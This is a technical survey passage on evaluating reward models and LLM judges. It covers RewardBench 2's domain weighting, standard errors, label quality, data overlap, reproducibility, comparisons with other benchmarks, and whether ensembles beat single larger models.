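|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on which response was accurate | 0.035 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | A program checked whether each response met a stated constraint | 0.104 |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check of every item | 0.091 |
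| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written rubrics, then a manual check of every item | 0.037 |
| Focus | 495 | The method of generation set the label, with no check of each item | 0.034 |
| Ties | 102 | Written and verified by hand | 0.163 |

For Focus, a language model slightly rewrote the user's prompt, and the responses to the rewritten prompts served as the incorrect responses. For example, a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945 comes with three incorrect responses about the bombings' aftermath. For Precise Instruction Following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, which helps keep their general quality equal. Only one meets the prompt's constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u".

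Each Safety item compares one response that fully or partly declines the request with three that comply. A reward model could therefore score well by always favouring refusals. The first RewardBench penalised this by including harmless prompts from XSTest.

The Ties domain covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score is a weighted combination of two tests. First, every correct answer must outscore every incorrect one. Second, the gap between the lowest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored incorrect one must be larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. Suppose a reward model scores three correct colours 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, and the highest-scored incorrect answer 1.5. It passes the first test but fails the second, because the lowest correct answer leads the incorrect one by only 0.5, while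 the correct answers span 1.0.

Malik and colleagues tested judges in two ways, by asking them to pick the best of the four responses and by asking them to rate each one separately from 1 to 10. They reported each judge's better result, which gives judges a slight advantage over reward models with only one way of scoring. Judges often gave several responses the same rating. If the correct response tied with one other for the top rating, the judge received half a point.

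### How the weights shape the average

The final score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores, so one Precise Instruction Following prompt moves it about three times as much as one Focus prompt, and one Ties prompt almost five times as much. The table below compares this official mean with one that weights every prompt equally, treating the Ties score as a proportion correct. The domain scores come from Malik and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, served as judges, and the other three models in the table are trained reward models.

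| Model | Factuality | Precise IF | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Official mean | Mean over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 | 88.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 | 80.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
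| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 | 81.1 |

The ranking of Gemini 2.5 Pro and QRM-Gemma-2-27B depends on the weighting. Gemini leads by 2.8 points on the official mean because of two small domains, Precise Instruction Following and Math. If every prompt counts equally, QRM-Gemma-2-27B leads by 2.6 points.

INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and Claude Opus 4 have the same official mean, but Claude leads by 8.6 points on Factuality and trails by 6.9 on Safety. A developer filtering out false claims would have reason to prefer Claude, and one rewarding refusals would have reason to prefer INF-ORM. The contrast is wider in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), whose method learns written scoring criteria for a judge. That method scores 81.9 on Precise Instruction Following and 72.4 on Safety, while the Skywork reward model used for comparison scores 64.1 and 96.7. In VentureBeat's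 *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on both benchmarks, advises users to look at the dimensions that matter to them instead of one overall score.

### The sampling error of one score

A different sample of prompts would have given a somewhat different score. If the prompts in each domain are independent draws from a larger pool, an accuracy of $p_d$ on $n_d$ prompts has variance $p_d(1-p_d)/n_d$. The standard error of the official mean is then

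$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{6} \frac{p_d(1-p_d)}{n_d}}$$

For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, again treating Ties as a proportion, and a 95% interval from about 82 to 86. Precise Instruction Following, Math and Ties contain 24% of the prompts but contribute 91% of the variance. A mean over prompts would have a standard error of about 0.7 points.

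The calculation accounts only for error from the choice of prompts. It leaves out wrong labels and differences between training runs of the same reward model with different seeds. It also doesn't give the right error for the difference between two models, which requires a paired test because both are scored on the same prompts.

### How close the top scores are to the ceiling

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1, the highest score in the RewardBench 2 paper, and was still the strongest conventional reward model in a June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026). Judges have since passed it on some domains. Yue and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash written guidance on how to evaluate each domain, which raised its mean over the five domains other than Ties from 68.3 to 86.8, compared with 84.7 for the Skywork model.

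Yue and colleagues wrote that guidance using 100 labelled items from each domain and tested it on the rest. Only 60 prompts were left in Precise Instruction Following, so the judge's score of 76.1 in that domain has a standard error of about 5.5 points. Safety had the second-largest gain, after Precise Instruction Following, rising from 68.0 to 96.4. The correct response in Safety always declines the request, so 100 examples may be enough to teach a judge the benchmark's convention without making it better at weighing requests in general.

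Focus and Safety are close to their ceilings, with top scores of 98.4 and 96.9. Averaging the best score in each domain from any of the models in these comparisons gives 90.8, almost 7 points above the Skywork model's average. No single model has reached 90.8, so the benchmark can still separate strong models, mostly through Factuality and its three smallest domains, where scores have more room to rise.

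### Label quality

Verifiable labels avoid much of the disagreement that limits human preference data. In the MultiPref dataset, several annotators judged the same pairs of responses, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that they disagreed about which response was better in 45.6% of examples. A benchmark built on such pairs partly measures which annotators a reward model agrees with.

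Labels from language models have a different problem, which is that models can share errors. For Factuality, GPT-4o sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. Malik and colleagues discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, around 30% of the total, and spot-checked the results. This filter removes errors that only one of the models makes, but not errors that both make.

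A reward model can then gain points by making the same errors. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same base model on two datasets. The one trained on GPT-4o's preference labels scored 74.3 on Factuality, and the one trained on Skywork's data scored 62.9. Some of that difference may come from learning GPT-4o's judgements, including its mistakes, though Claude's check should limit the effect.

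Wrong labels also lower the highest score an accurate reward model can reach. If 5% of the Factuality labels were wrong, a perfect reward model would score 95% there and lose about 0.8 points on the official mean. Labels are more reliable in Precise Instruction Following, where a program checks them, and in Math, where people checked every item.

### Training-data overlap and "metric capture"

Public benchmark prompts can end up in training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that the developers of the Skywork reward models removed 4,957 preference pairs from their training set after finding that they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. The model trained on the cleaned set therefore has a more trustworthy score on the first RewardBench. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B shares some of its training data with the Skywork model, so the two models' high scores are not entirely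 independent.

RewardBench 2 reduces this risk by using previously unreleased prompts, which its builders checked for overlap with twenty common evaluations of language models. This protection is partial because the Safety prompts come from an existing dataset, CoCoNot, and publishing the benchmark made the other prompts available to later developers.

A benchmark can also lose its value without any overlap. If developers keep the training data and settings that score best on RewardBench, their models will gradually specialise in it. Malik and colleagues call this "metric capture" and suggest that it may have happened to the first version. They compared scores on the two versions and found a weaker correlation among outside developers' models than among those they trained themselves. However, the outside models also differed more in design and training data, which could weaken the correlation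 by itself.

### Reproducing a score

The same reward model can get different scores on the same data. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* investigates a report that one model's accuracy on 985 pairs changed with the batch size, the number of texts processed at once. The reported accuracy was 42.9% with a batch size of 1, 47.6% with 2 and 48.0% with 3.

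The causes were ordinary software details. Some reward models produce their score at a marker at the end of the text, and the software sometimes cut that marker off. Padding, which brings texts in a batch to equal length, also changed some scores, as did formatting a conversation differently than in training. Fixing the cutting and padding reduced the variation, but a strong reward model's score still ranged from 76.4% to 77.6% depending on batch size. Interconnects concludes that an error of 1% to 3% is unavoidable on most results.

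The paper by Malik and colleagues reports RewardBench 2 scores for the same 17 reward models twice, and the two sets of scores differ by up to 0.6 points. A gain of a point or less over a published score is therefore weak evidence that a model is better, unless the same researchers ran both models with the same software.

### RM-Bench, RMB and JudgeBench

Three other benchmarks use different kinds of pairs and labels.

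| Benchmark | Format | What decides the label | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Pairs, with each response in three styles | Correctness | 50% |
| RMB | Pairs and best-of-N lists | A language model's preference | 50% on pairs, lower on lists |
| JudgeBench | Pairs | Objective correctness | 50% |

RM-Bench tests whether style can mislead a reward model. It reuses prompts from the first RewardBench, so training-data overlap with one benchmark is likely to affect the other. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports that RM-Bench has 129 chat, 441 safety, 529 maths and 228 code prompts. Each pair has three versions of the correct response and three of the incorrect one, written in different styles, which gives nine comparisons. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, and the incorrect response has it in the hard ones.

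An average over these levels can hide a serious weakness. In the results that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 averages 67.6%, but it scores 88.9% on easy comparisons and 42.1% on hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The newest Skywork model in the same table scores 97.6% on easy comparisons, 93.5% on hard ones and 96.0% overall, so RM-Bench now leaves much less room for improvement than RewardBench 2.

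RMB is far larger, with 25,845 items across 49 practical applications. Its labels record what a language model preferred, so they are easier to produce in bulk but less reliable than correctness labels. JudgeBench tests whether a model can identify which of two responses is objectively correct. Wang and colleagues use it to check correctness, along with part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, another reward model benchmark.

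The choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking. In a September 2026 table by Wang and colleagues, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 76.7 on RewardBench 2 and Starling-RM-34B scores 45.5. On RMB's pairs, Starling scores 72.0 and QRM scores 53.4, the lowest result on those pairs in the table. Both models date from 2024, but the reversal shows that a score can depend heavily on a benchmark's prompts and labels.

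Malik and colleagues found much closer agreement between benchmarks in their own 17 reward models. Scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.96 with scores on RM-Bench and 0.97 with scores on the first RewardBench. But the researchers had deliberately trained three of the models on reversed preferences, and these scored very poorly, taking the bottom three places on all three benchmarks. Leaving them out lowers the correlations to 0.78 and 0.90, so the benchmarks agree less closely about which of the working models are best.

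### What a fixed set of answers leaves out

Accuracy ignores the size of the margin between the scores of chosen and rejected responses, but small margins make a result fragile. In the batch-size tests, the average margin was 0.8 for a weak reward model and 2.6 for the strong one, and Interconnects suggests that wider margins make a model's choices less sensitive to numerical noise. Ties is the only RewardBench 2 domain in which margins affect the score, and only their relative sizes count there. Rescaling all of a model's scores leaves the benchmark average unchanged, so the average doesn't measure calibration.

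Most benchmark items also mix responses from different language models. RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 models, some of which its builders instructed to make mistakes. In the Factuality subset, reward models detected these deliberate errors more easily than natural ones. In best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, a reward model instead compares several answers that the same policy wrote to the same prompt, and these may differ much less.

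Comparing responses from different language models can introduce another bias. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on the same base model tended to rank responses from that model, or from closely related ones, higher than other reward models did. This preference can change which of two models' answers a reward model picks. It matters less when all the candidates come from one policy, because most of the advantage then applies equally to every candidate.

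The builders of a benchmark choose its responses before anyone optimises against the reward model under test. These responses contain errors that language models commonly make or that the builders thought to add. Training pushes a policy toward whatever the reward model overrates, which may be a kind of text that no test set includes. A reward model could score 95% on a benchmark and still have a flaw that training exposes within a few hundred steps.

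## Benchmark comparisons of reward-model ensembles with single models

An ensemble takes more resources to build than any one of its members, and usually more to run. A higher benchmark score alone therefore doesn't show that averaging was a good use of the extra resources. That depends on which resources the comparison holds equal and which single model the ensemble is compared with.

### What "similar size" can mean

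Suppose a developer is choosing among an ensemble of four reward models with 8 billion parameters (8B) each, one 32B model, one 8B backbone with ten scoring heads, and one 8B model made by averaging the weights of four fine-tuned ones. The table below shows the computation for each option as a multiple of that for a single 8B model, assuming that computation is proportional to the number of parameters and that every training run passes once over the same $n$ preference pairs.

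| | Four 8B models | One 32B model | Ten heads on one 8B backbone | Weight average of four 8B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in memory when scoring | 32B | 32B | 8B | 8B |
| Computation per scored response | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning computation | 4 | 4 | About 1 | 4 |
| Distinct preference labels seen | $n$ | $n$ | $n$ | $n$ |

Four separate 8B models match the 32B model on every row, so the 32B model is the natural comparison for them. The ten heads match an ordinary 8B model. The weight average takes as much compute to train as the 32B model but only as much to run as one 8B model, so the fair comparison depends on whether the developer is short of compute for training or for scoring. If each of the four members were trained on its own set of $n$ labels, the ensemble would use $4n$ labels, and a single model trained on all of them would be the better comparison.

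Adapters save memory but not computation, because each adapter changes the backbone's internal layers and the whole model has to run once per adapter. The backbone may also need some training of its own first. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that training only adapters worked poorly when the language model had not already been trained to predict rewards.

Sharing one model among several heads saves a lot of storage. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, one reward model of about 2 billion parameters takes up 9.34 gigabytes on disk, so ten separate ones would need about 90. The researchers instead trained the whole model once with a single head, froze it, and trained ten heads of 2,048 weights each. This added about 20,000 parameters and left the size on disk at 9.34 gigabytes.

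The table leaves out pretraining. Four 8B reward models fine-tuned from one base model share a single pretraining run, and a 32B base model takes far more computation to pretrain than an 8B one. Developers who start from openly released models benefit from this pretraining without doing it themselves. A 32B reward model may encode facts that are missing from all the 8B models, and averaging can't supply them.

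### Choosing the single model to beat

Comparing the ensemble with its average member shows whether averaging beats picking a member at random. Because the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, averaging the members' rewards never gives a higher loss than the members' average loss. The member that did best on validation data is a more realistic baseline, and harder to beat, because a developer who doesn't use an ensemble would normally deploy it. Comparing the ensemble with one larger model shows whether the same compute budget could have been better used.

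Some papers compare the ensemble with whichever member scored best on the test itself. This baseline is slightly too strong, because part of that member's lead is luck. Suppose ten members have the same true accuracy, and exactly one of any two members is right on 10% of the 1,763 RewardBench 2 prompts outside Ties. The best scorer will then beat that true accuracy by about 0.8 points on average. If the share were 20% on the 160 Precise Instruction Following prompts, the best scorer there would beat it by almost 4 points on average.

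### Averaging two whole models

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) averages the scores of two multimodal reward models, which can judge answers about images and video as well as text. The two models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B and were trained on the same seven datasets. The multimodal figure below is an average over three benchmarks.

| | Qwen member | InternVL member | Ensemble | Gain over average member | Gain over better member |
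|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal average | 81.0 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| RewardBench | 80.9 | 86.0 | 85.8 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| RM-Bench | 68.7 | 76.2 | 75.7 | 3.3 | −0.5 |

The ensemble beats the average of its two members' scores by 2 to 3 points everywhere. Its main advantage is that it handles both multimodal and text prompts well, while neither member is strong on both. But a simple rule that sends each prompt to the better member, Qwen for multimodal prompts and InternVL for text, would score 81.0 on the multimodal average and 86.0 on RewardBench while running only one model per response. Averaging the members beats this rule by 1.6 points on multimodal prompts but does slightly worse on text.

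The researchers also tried weighting each member by its accuracy or average score margin on 1,000 items sampled from the training datasets. Both versions scored 82.3 on RewardBench, 3.5 points below the plain mean. The accuracy-weighted result is odd because, unless one member was far more accurate than the other, the weights should have been nearly equal and the score close to that of the plain mean. The methods may have differed in some other way, such as how they scaled the scores.

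Adding a third member, a text-only Qwen3 8B model, raised the ensemble's RewardBench score from 85.8 to 88.3. The researchers attribute the gain to diversity, but the new member may simply be better than the other two. The comparison doesn't include the new member's own score, and elsewhere in the paper the text-only models outperform the Qwen vision model on text.

For their final system, the researchers combined two models that were more closely related, one built on Qwen2-VL-7B and the other on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The ensemble outscored the better of the two models on all three multimodal benchmarks, by 1.2 points on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, 2.3 on VL-RewardBench and 0.8 on Multimodal RewardBench.

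### Testing whether a difference is real

Both systems answer the same items, so the items that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. Let $b$ be the number of items that only the ensemble gets right and $c$ the number that only the single model gets right. If the two were equally accurate, each of these $b+c$ items would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven:

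$$p = 2\,P\big(X \ge \max(b,c)\big), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}\big(b+c, \tfrac12\big)$$

with $p$ set to 1 when $b=c$. For large counts, $z = (b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ gives nearly the same answer, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is conventionally significant.

The $p$-value depends on both the net gain and the number of items on which the two models disagree. If the ensemble is right on 60 disputed items and the single model is right on the other 40, $p$ is 0.057. If the split is 160 to 140, the net gain is still 20 items, but $p$ is about 0.27.

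The BaseReward pair's result on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench is a good worked example because the benchmark is small. The published percentages imply 170 items and the following counts, although the single model's multiple-choice percentage is half a point too high to match exactly.

| Category | Items | Single model right | Ensemble right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 42 | 40 | 37 | −3 |
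| Long answers | 37 | 36 | 37 | +1 |
| Short answers | 34 | 32 | 33 | +1 |
| Safety | 32 | 26 | 28 | +2 |
| Video | 25 | 22 | 23 | +1 |
| All | 170 | 156 | 158 | +2 |

The ensemble's lead of 1.2 points is two items. The published scores don't give $b$ and $c$ directly, but the table limits them. The ensemble must have lost at least three items and won at least five. The single model made only 14 mistakes, so the ensemble can't have won more than 14 items or, given its two-item lead, lost more than 12. A split of 5 to 3 gives a $p$ of 0.73, a split of 14 to 12 gives 0.85, and every possible split in between also gives a $p$ far too high to show a real difference.

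Multimodal RewardBench has 5,000 items, so the pair's lead of 0.8 points there amounts to about 40 items if all items count equally. That lead would be statistically significant only if the ensemble and the single model differed on no more than about 415 items, or 8%. Publishing the item-by-item results would show whether this was the case.

When a benchmark averages scores over domains, its prompts don't all count equally, so the test has to change slightly. The researcher can resample prompts with replacement within each domain, keeping both systems' results on each prompt together, and recompute the difference between the systems' averages thousands of times. If the middle 95% of those differences excludes zero, the difference between the systems is significant at the 5% level.

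Neither method accounts for the randomness of training. A statistically significant result shows only that one particular ensemble beats one particular model on prompts like those in the test. To show that this kind of ensemble generally beats this kind of single model, researchers have to train several of each with different seeds.

### Choosing members and weights on the test set

A paired test is misleading if the researcher used the test items to choose the ensemble's members. Ten candidate members can form $N = 1{,}023$ different ensembles, and even if all of these were equally accurate, the one that scored best on the test would look better than the rest. With the disagreement rates assumed above, each score has about half a point of random error that is independent of the others, so the bound $\sqrt{2\log N}$ from the theory of selection allows a false gain of up to 2 points. The false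 gain would be smaller in practice, because ensembles with many members in common make similar mistakes.

Ensemble members and weights should be chosen on labelled items that are separate from the test items. Yue and colleagues split RewardBench 2 this way to write their judge guidance, and the same split would also work for choosing ensemble weights. The comparison should still count the labels used for choosing, and the single model should get them too, either for further training or for picking the best member.

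### Many heads or adapters on one backbone

*RewardUQ* compares four methods on the first RewardBench. Two are ensembles, one imitates an ensemble, and one uses a single head.

| Method | How it produces a score and an uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Head ensemble | Mean and spread of 20 small neural networks on a frozen backbone |
| Adapter ensemble | Mean and spread of eight adapters, each with its own head |
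| Dropout | Mean and spread of 20 scores from one fine-tuned model, each with different parts of its final representation switched off at random |
| Bayesian linear head | One linear head on a frozen backbone, with a formula for its uncertainty |

The Bayesian method treats the weights of the head as uncertain. If $z$ is the backbone's representation of a prompt and response, the uncertainty of the score is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, where the matrix $H$ summarizes how the chosen and rejected responses differed in the training data. Uncertainty is high for a response whose representation points in a direction that the training pairs rarely covered. The method needs only one pass through the backbone and no second ensemble member.

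The researchers trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each. They started from either general Qwen3 models with 0.6B to 32B parameters or Skywork reward models built on Qwen3 with 0.6B to 8B. To limit compute, they ran the adapter and dropout methods only on models up to 4B. They tuned each method on a validation set from UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets, and kept RewardBench for the final test.

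#### The ranking score

To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* combines accuracy and confidence. Let $a$ be accuracy, $t$ the share of pairs that a method gets right with confidence (with intervals that don't overlap), and $f$ the share that it gets wrong with confidence. The score is

$$\text{RS}_\alpha = \frac{t}{a+\alpha(1-a)} - \frac{f}{(1-a)+\alpha a}$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$ in the main results. A more accurate method can rank lower. Suppose one method has an accuracy of 80%, with $t = 0.50$ and $f = 0.05$, and another has an accuracy of 85%, with $t = 0.45$ and $f = 0.05$. The first scores 0.46 and the second 0.36, because the second is less often confident when it is right.

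#### Results on accuracy and calibration

The single Bayesian head has the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of 20 heads scores higher when both are trained on UltraFeedback. The paper plots accuracies but does not tabulate them. In the plots, methods that start from a Skywork reward model are more accurate than those that start from a general Qwen3 model, and accuracy generally rises or levels off as model size increases.

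Starting from a reward model helps the two frozen-backbone methods most. With a general Qwen3 backbone, they fall behind the adapter and dropout methods. Averaging 20 heads can't add information that a frozen representation lacks, while the adapter and dropout methods can change the text representation to suit the task.

The methods have similar calibration. For the 0.6B and 4B models trained on UltraFeedback, the average gap between predicted and observed preference rates stays below 0.1 for every method. This is partly because the researchers kept only settings with a gap below 0.05 on the validation data. The intervals also look well calibrated, but the measure penalises only intervals that are too narrow, so a method can score well with intervals that are too wide. The head ensemble's intervals became much less reliable at 32B with a general backbone, which the researchers suggest was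 caused by overfitting.

#### Do size and initialisation matter most?

*RewardUQ* concludes that model size and initialisation affect performance more than the choice of method. The experiments support this as practical advice, but the comparison is uneven because model size varies by a factor of more than 50, while the methods are four fairly similar ways of adding uncertainty to one backbone. The initialisations also differ in training data. The Skywork models had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs, around 420 times as many as UltraFeedback contains, so their advantage reflects the extra labelled data. Any overlap between those pairs and RewardBench would add to that advantage.

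The study also lacks an ordinary single-head version of the head ensemble, so it can't isolate the benefit of averaging. The Bayesian method is the nearest substitute, but its head is linear, whereas the ensemble's heads have two layers. The researchers also set the interval widths differently, multiplying the uncertainty by 2 for the head ensemble and by 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Wider intervals overlap more often, so this choice affects how many predictions count as confident and therefore the ranking. Still, if averaging 20 heads greatly improved accuracy, one linear head would be unlikely to rank first in most settings.

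### Averaging weights

A score published for a single reward model can come from a model made by averaging the weights of others. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained an 8B reward model that rates several attributes of a response, such as helpfulness and coherence, and gives each rating as a normal distribution. They tried two training methods. One fits the distributions to the ratings in the training data by maximum likelihood, and the other samples a rating from the distribution and reduces its squared error.

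Merging two models trained with different seeds by averaging their weights raised the RewardBench score of the squared-error version but lowered that of the likelihood version. An otherwise similar model without distributions improved only slightly. Lou and colleagues suggest that merging adds noise to the weights and that a model trained on randomly drawn ratings tolerates this noise better. They therefore used a merged model for the squared-error version, which they included in their main RewardBench comparison.

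| Model | Started from Skywork | Started from FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Further training, no distributions | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Distributions, squared error, two seeds merged | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Distributions, likelihood, not merged | 91.7 | 87.6 |

With the weaker starting model, the merged version gains 5.5 points, but further training without distributions provides 3.9 of them. Merging and the new training method together account for at most the remaining 1.6. With the stronger starting model, the gain is 0.4 points. In the Chat section, the merged model gets one fewer prompt right than its starting model.

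On RewardBench 2, this model scores 73.9 and its Skywork starting model 73.1, according to the table by Malik and colleagues. In prompt counts, it gets 4 more right in Precise Instruction Following, 2 more in Math and 7 more in Focus, but 5 fewer in Factuality and 7 fewer in Safety, for a net gain of one prompt out of 1,763. The rest of the 0.8-point lead comes from Ties and from the extra weight given to small domains.

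The overlap between Skywork's training data and the first RewardBench also affects the earlier scores. Lou and colleagues used the overlapping dataset to train an optional component that combines the attribute ratings. Removing this component lowered the RewardBench average only slightly, to 92.6. But the rest of the model was still initialized from Skywork's weights, so the overlapping data may still have affected that score.

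Lou and colleagues also built an ensemble of three separate models, but they report no RewardBench score for it. They used it to detect unreliable scores, measuring uncertainty as the largest gap between any two members' scores. On 2,000 held-out prompts, accuracy was higher among responses with small gaps, so disagreement carried some information about errors. This doesn't establish that the ensemble's mean was more accurate than a single model, because the higher figure leaves out the harder cases.

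#### Merging in a model from another field

A weight average can include a model that isn't a reward model at all. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, merged a 7B reward model with language models that other training had made good at mathematics or code. All of them came from the same base model, Llama 2. For the shared layers, the merged parameters are

$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{specialist}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reward}}$$

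and the scoring head comes from the reward model unchanged. The merged model costs no more to run than the original, and the method needs no preference data about mathematics or code beyond a small validation set for choosing $\lambda$.

| RewardBench subset | Reward model alone | With MAmmoTH (mathematics) | With a code model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 47.6 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
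| Safety | 44.6 | 43.8 | 43.9 |
| Code | 78.9 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| Maths | 68.2 | 85.2 | 71.8 |

Merging with the mathematics model raises the mean of the four main sections from 65.4 to 67.3. The increase comes from a 17-point gain in maths and a smaller gain in code. The merged model gets about 13 fewer prompts right in Chat Hard and about 6 fewer in Safety. Lin and colleagues describe these losses as insignificant, but the original reward model already scored below 50% in both sections.

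The maths gain probably overstates the improvement in judging mathematics, because a model can also raise its score on RewardBench's maths pairs by recognising human writing. Lin and colleagues also tested best-of-16 on grade-school problems, where recognising human writing doesn't help because the same language model writes all 16 solutions. Merging raised accuracy on this test from 35.3% to 40.5%. With a different reward model, based on Mistral, merging raised the RewardBench maths score by 30 points but best-of-16 accuracy by only 2.4. The two tests use different problems, and a reward model can't pick a correct solution if none of the 16 is correct, but the gap is still large enough to make the benchmark gain a poor estimate of the practical gain.

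Lin and colleagues compared merging with training the reward model on their validation data. Training on the maths portion raised the RewardBench maths score by only half a point, so the specialist model supplied something that the small dataset could not. Merging in a specialist also has an advantage over adding another seed, which contributes no new subject knowledge.

### One larger model

The RewardBench 2 results from 2025 include the single-model scores that an ensemble has to beat. Skywork trained reward models of several sizes with the same method, so readers can use the table to compare sizes and base models.

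| Change | Scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork method, Qwen3 base, 4B to 8B | 75.5 to 78.4 | 2.9 |
| Skywork method, 8B, Qwen3 base to Llama 3.1 base | 78.4 to 84.1 | 5.7 |
| Ai2 reward models, Llama 3.1 base, 8B to 70B | 72.8 to 76.1 | 3.3 |

Changing the base model raised the score about twice as much as doubling the model's size, without increasing the compute needed to run the reward model. Almost half of that gain came from Precise Instruction Following, where the Llama version got 26 more of the 160 prompts right. The same 8B model scored 7.6 points above INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which is almost nine times its size. Parameter count is therefore a weak guide to accuracy when training data and base models differ, and an ensemble may outperform a larger single model only because the larger model was badly trained.

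A short search found no published RewardBench 2 score for a reward-model ensemble, apart from merged models such as the one by Lou and colleagues. It also found no study comparing an ensemble with a single reward model of equal total size on any reward benchmark.

The BaseReward experiments come closest to comparing an ensemble with a larger single model. Zhang and colleagues also trained single reward models on the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL. On the average of the three multimodal scores used for the ensembles, the 32B model scored 82.1 and the 7B model 80.1, a gain of 1.9 points before rounding. An ensemble of a 7B and an 8B model gained 1.6 points over its better member, with less than half the parameters of the 32B model. The larger model's advantage was greater on text, where it scored 83.4 on RewardBench and the 7B model scored 75.8. The 7B model's scores differ between the two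 experiments, which suggests that they used different training data, so the gains from ensembling and from using a larger model are only roughly comparable.

For neural networks in general, *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) finds little difference between an ensemble and a larger single model with the same total number of parameters. Its theory covers random-feature models, in which the hidden units are random and training adjusts only the weights on their outputs. The paper compares $M$ models of $D$ features each with one model that has all $MD$ features, and proves that the difference between their predictions becomes negligible as $D$ grows. Its experiments with ordinary neural networks show a similar pattern.

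This may not carry over to reward models, because they acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining. Splitting a fixed number of random features among several members loses little performance, whereas four 8B language models may lack abilities that a 32B model has. However, members with different base models may have complementary strengths. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that cautious ensembles still helped under optimisation with reward models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which suggests that the benefits of size and ensembling can add up, at least among small models.

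It would be easy to test ensembles directly against larger single models, using models that already exist or that developers know how to make. Two 4B Skywork models with different seeds have about as many parameters as one 8B model, and their average would need to score 2.9 points higher than one 4B model to match the 8B model. Nine of Ai2's 8B models would take about as much compute to run as its 70B model, and together they would need to score 3.3 points higher than one 8B model to match it.

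The earlier example with normally distributed errors, where a single member is right 84% of the time, gives a rough idea of whether such gains are plausible.

| Correlation between members' errors | Gain from two members | Gain from nine members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.7 points | 5.2 points |
| 0.8 | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Gain needed to match the larger model | 2.9 points | 3.3 points |

Under the example's assumptions, two 4B models would match the 8B model if their errors had a correlation of about 0.57, and nine 8B models would match the 70B model at a correlation of about 0.73. At higher correlations, the larger model would score higher. These figures are only indicative because the example uses pairs of equal difficulty, while most of RewardBench 2 requires a model to pick the best of four responses to prompts of varying difficulty.

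## Benchmark comparisons of combined language-model judges

Judges are easier to combine than trained reward models because a developer can run a judge again, reword its prompt or add another company's model without training anything. Papers call all three methods ensembles, although each reduces different errors.

| What is combined | Error that averaging reduces | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
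| Repeated calls to one model with one prompt | Random variation from call to call | The model's biases under that prompt |
| One model under several prompts | Biases that depend on the wording or format of the prompt | Biases the model has under every prompt |
| A panel of different models | Biases of individual models, such as a preference for their own text | Biases common to all the models |

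Repeated calls bring the average score closer to the model's long-run average, even when that average favours the wrong response.

### Repeated calls to one judge

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* measures how calling a judge model repeatedly affects its accuracy on 1,753 RewardBench 2 items, excluding the Ties domain. The judge rates each response from 1 to 10 on several calls, and the response with the highest mean rating wins. If two responses share the highest mean, the item counts as wrong. The table gives accuracy for three OpenAI models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off.

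| Judge | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls | 5 calls | 6 calls | 7 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
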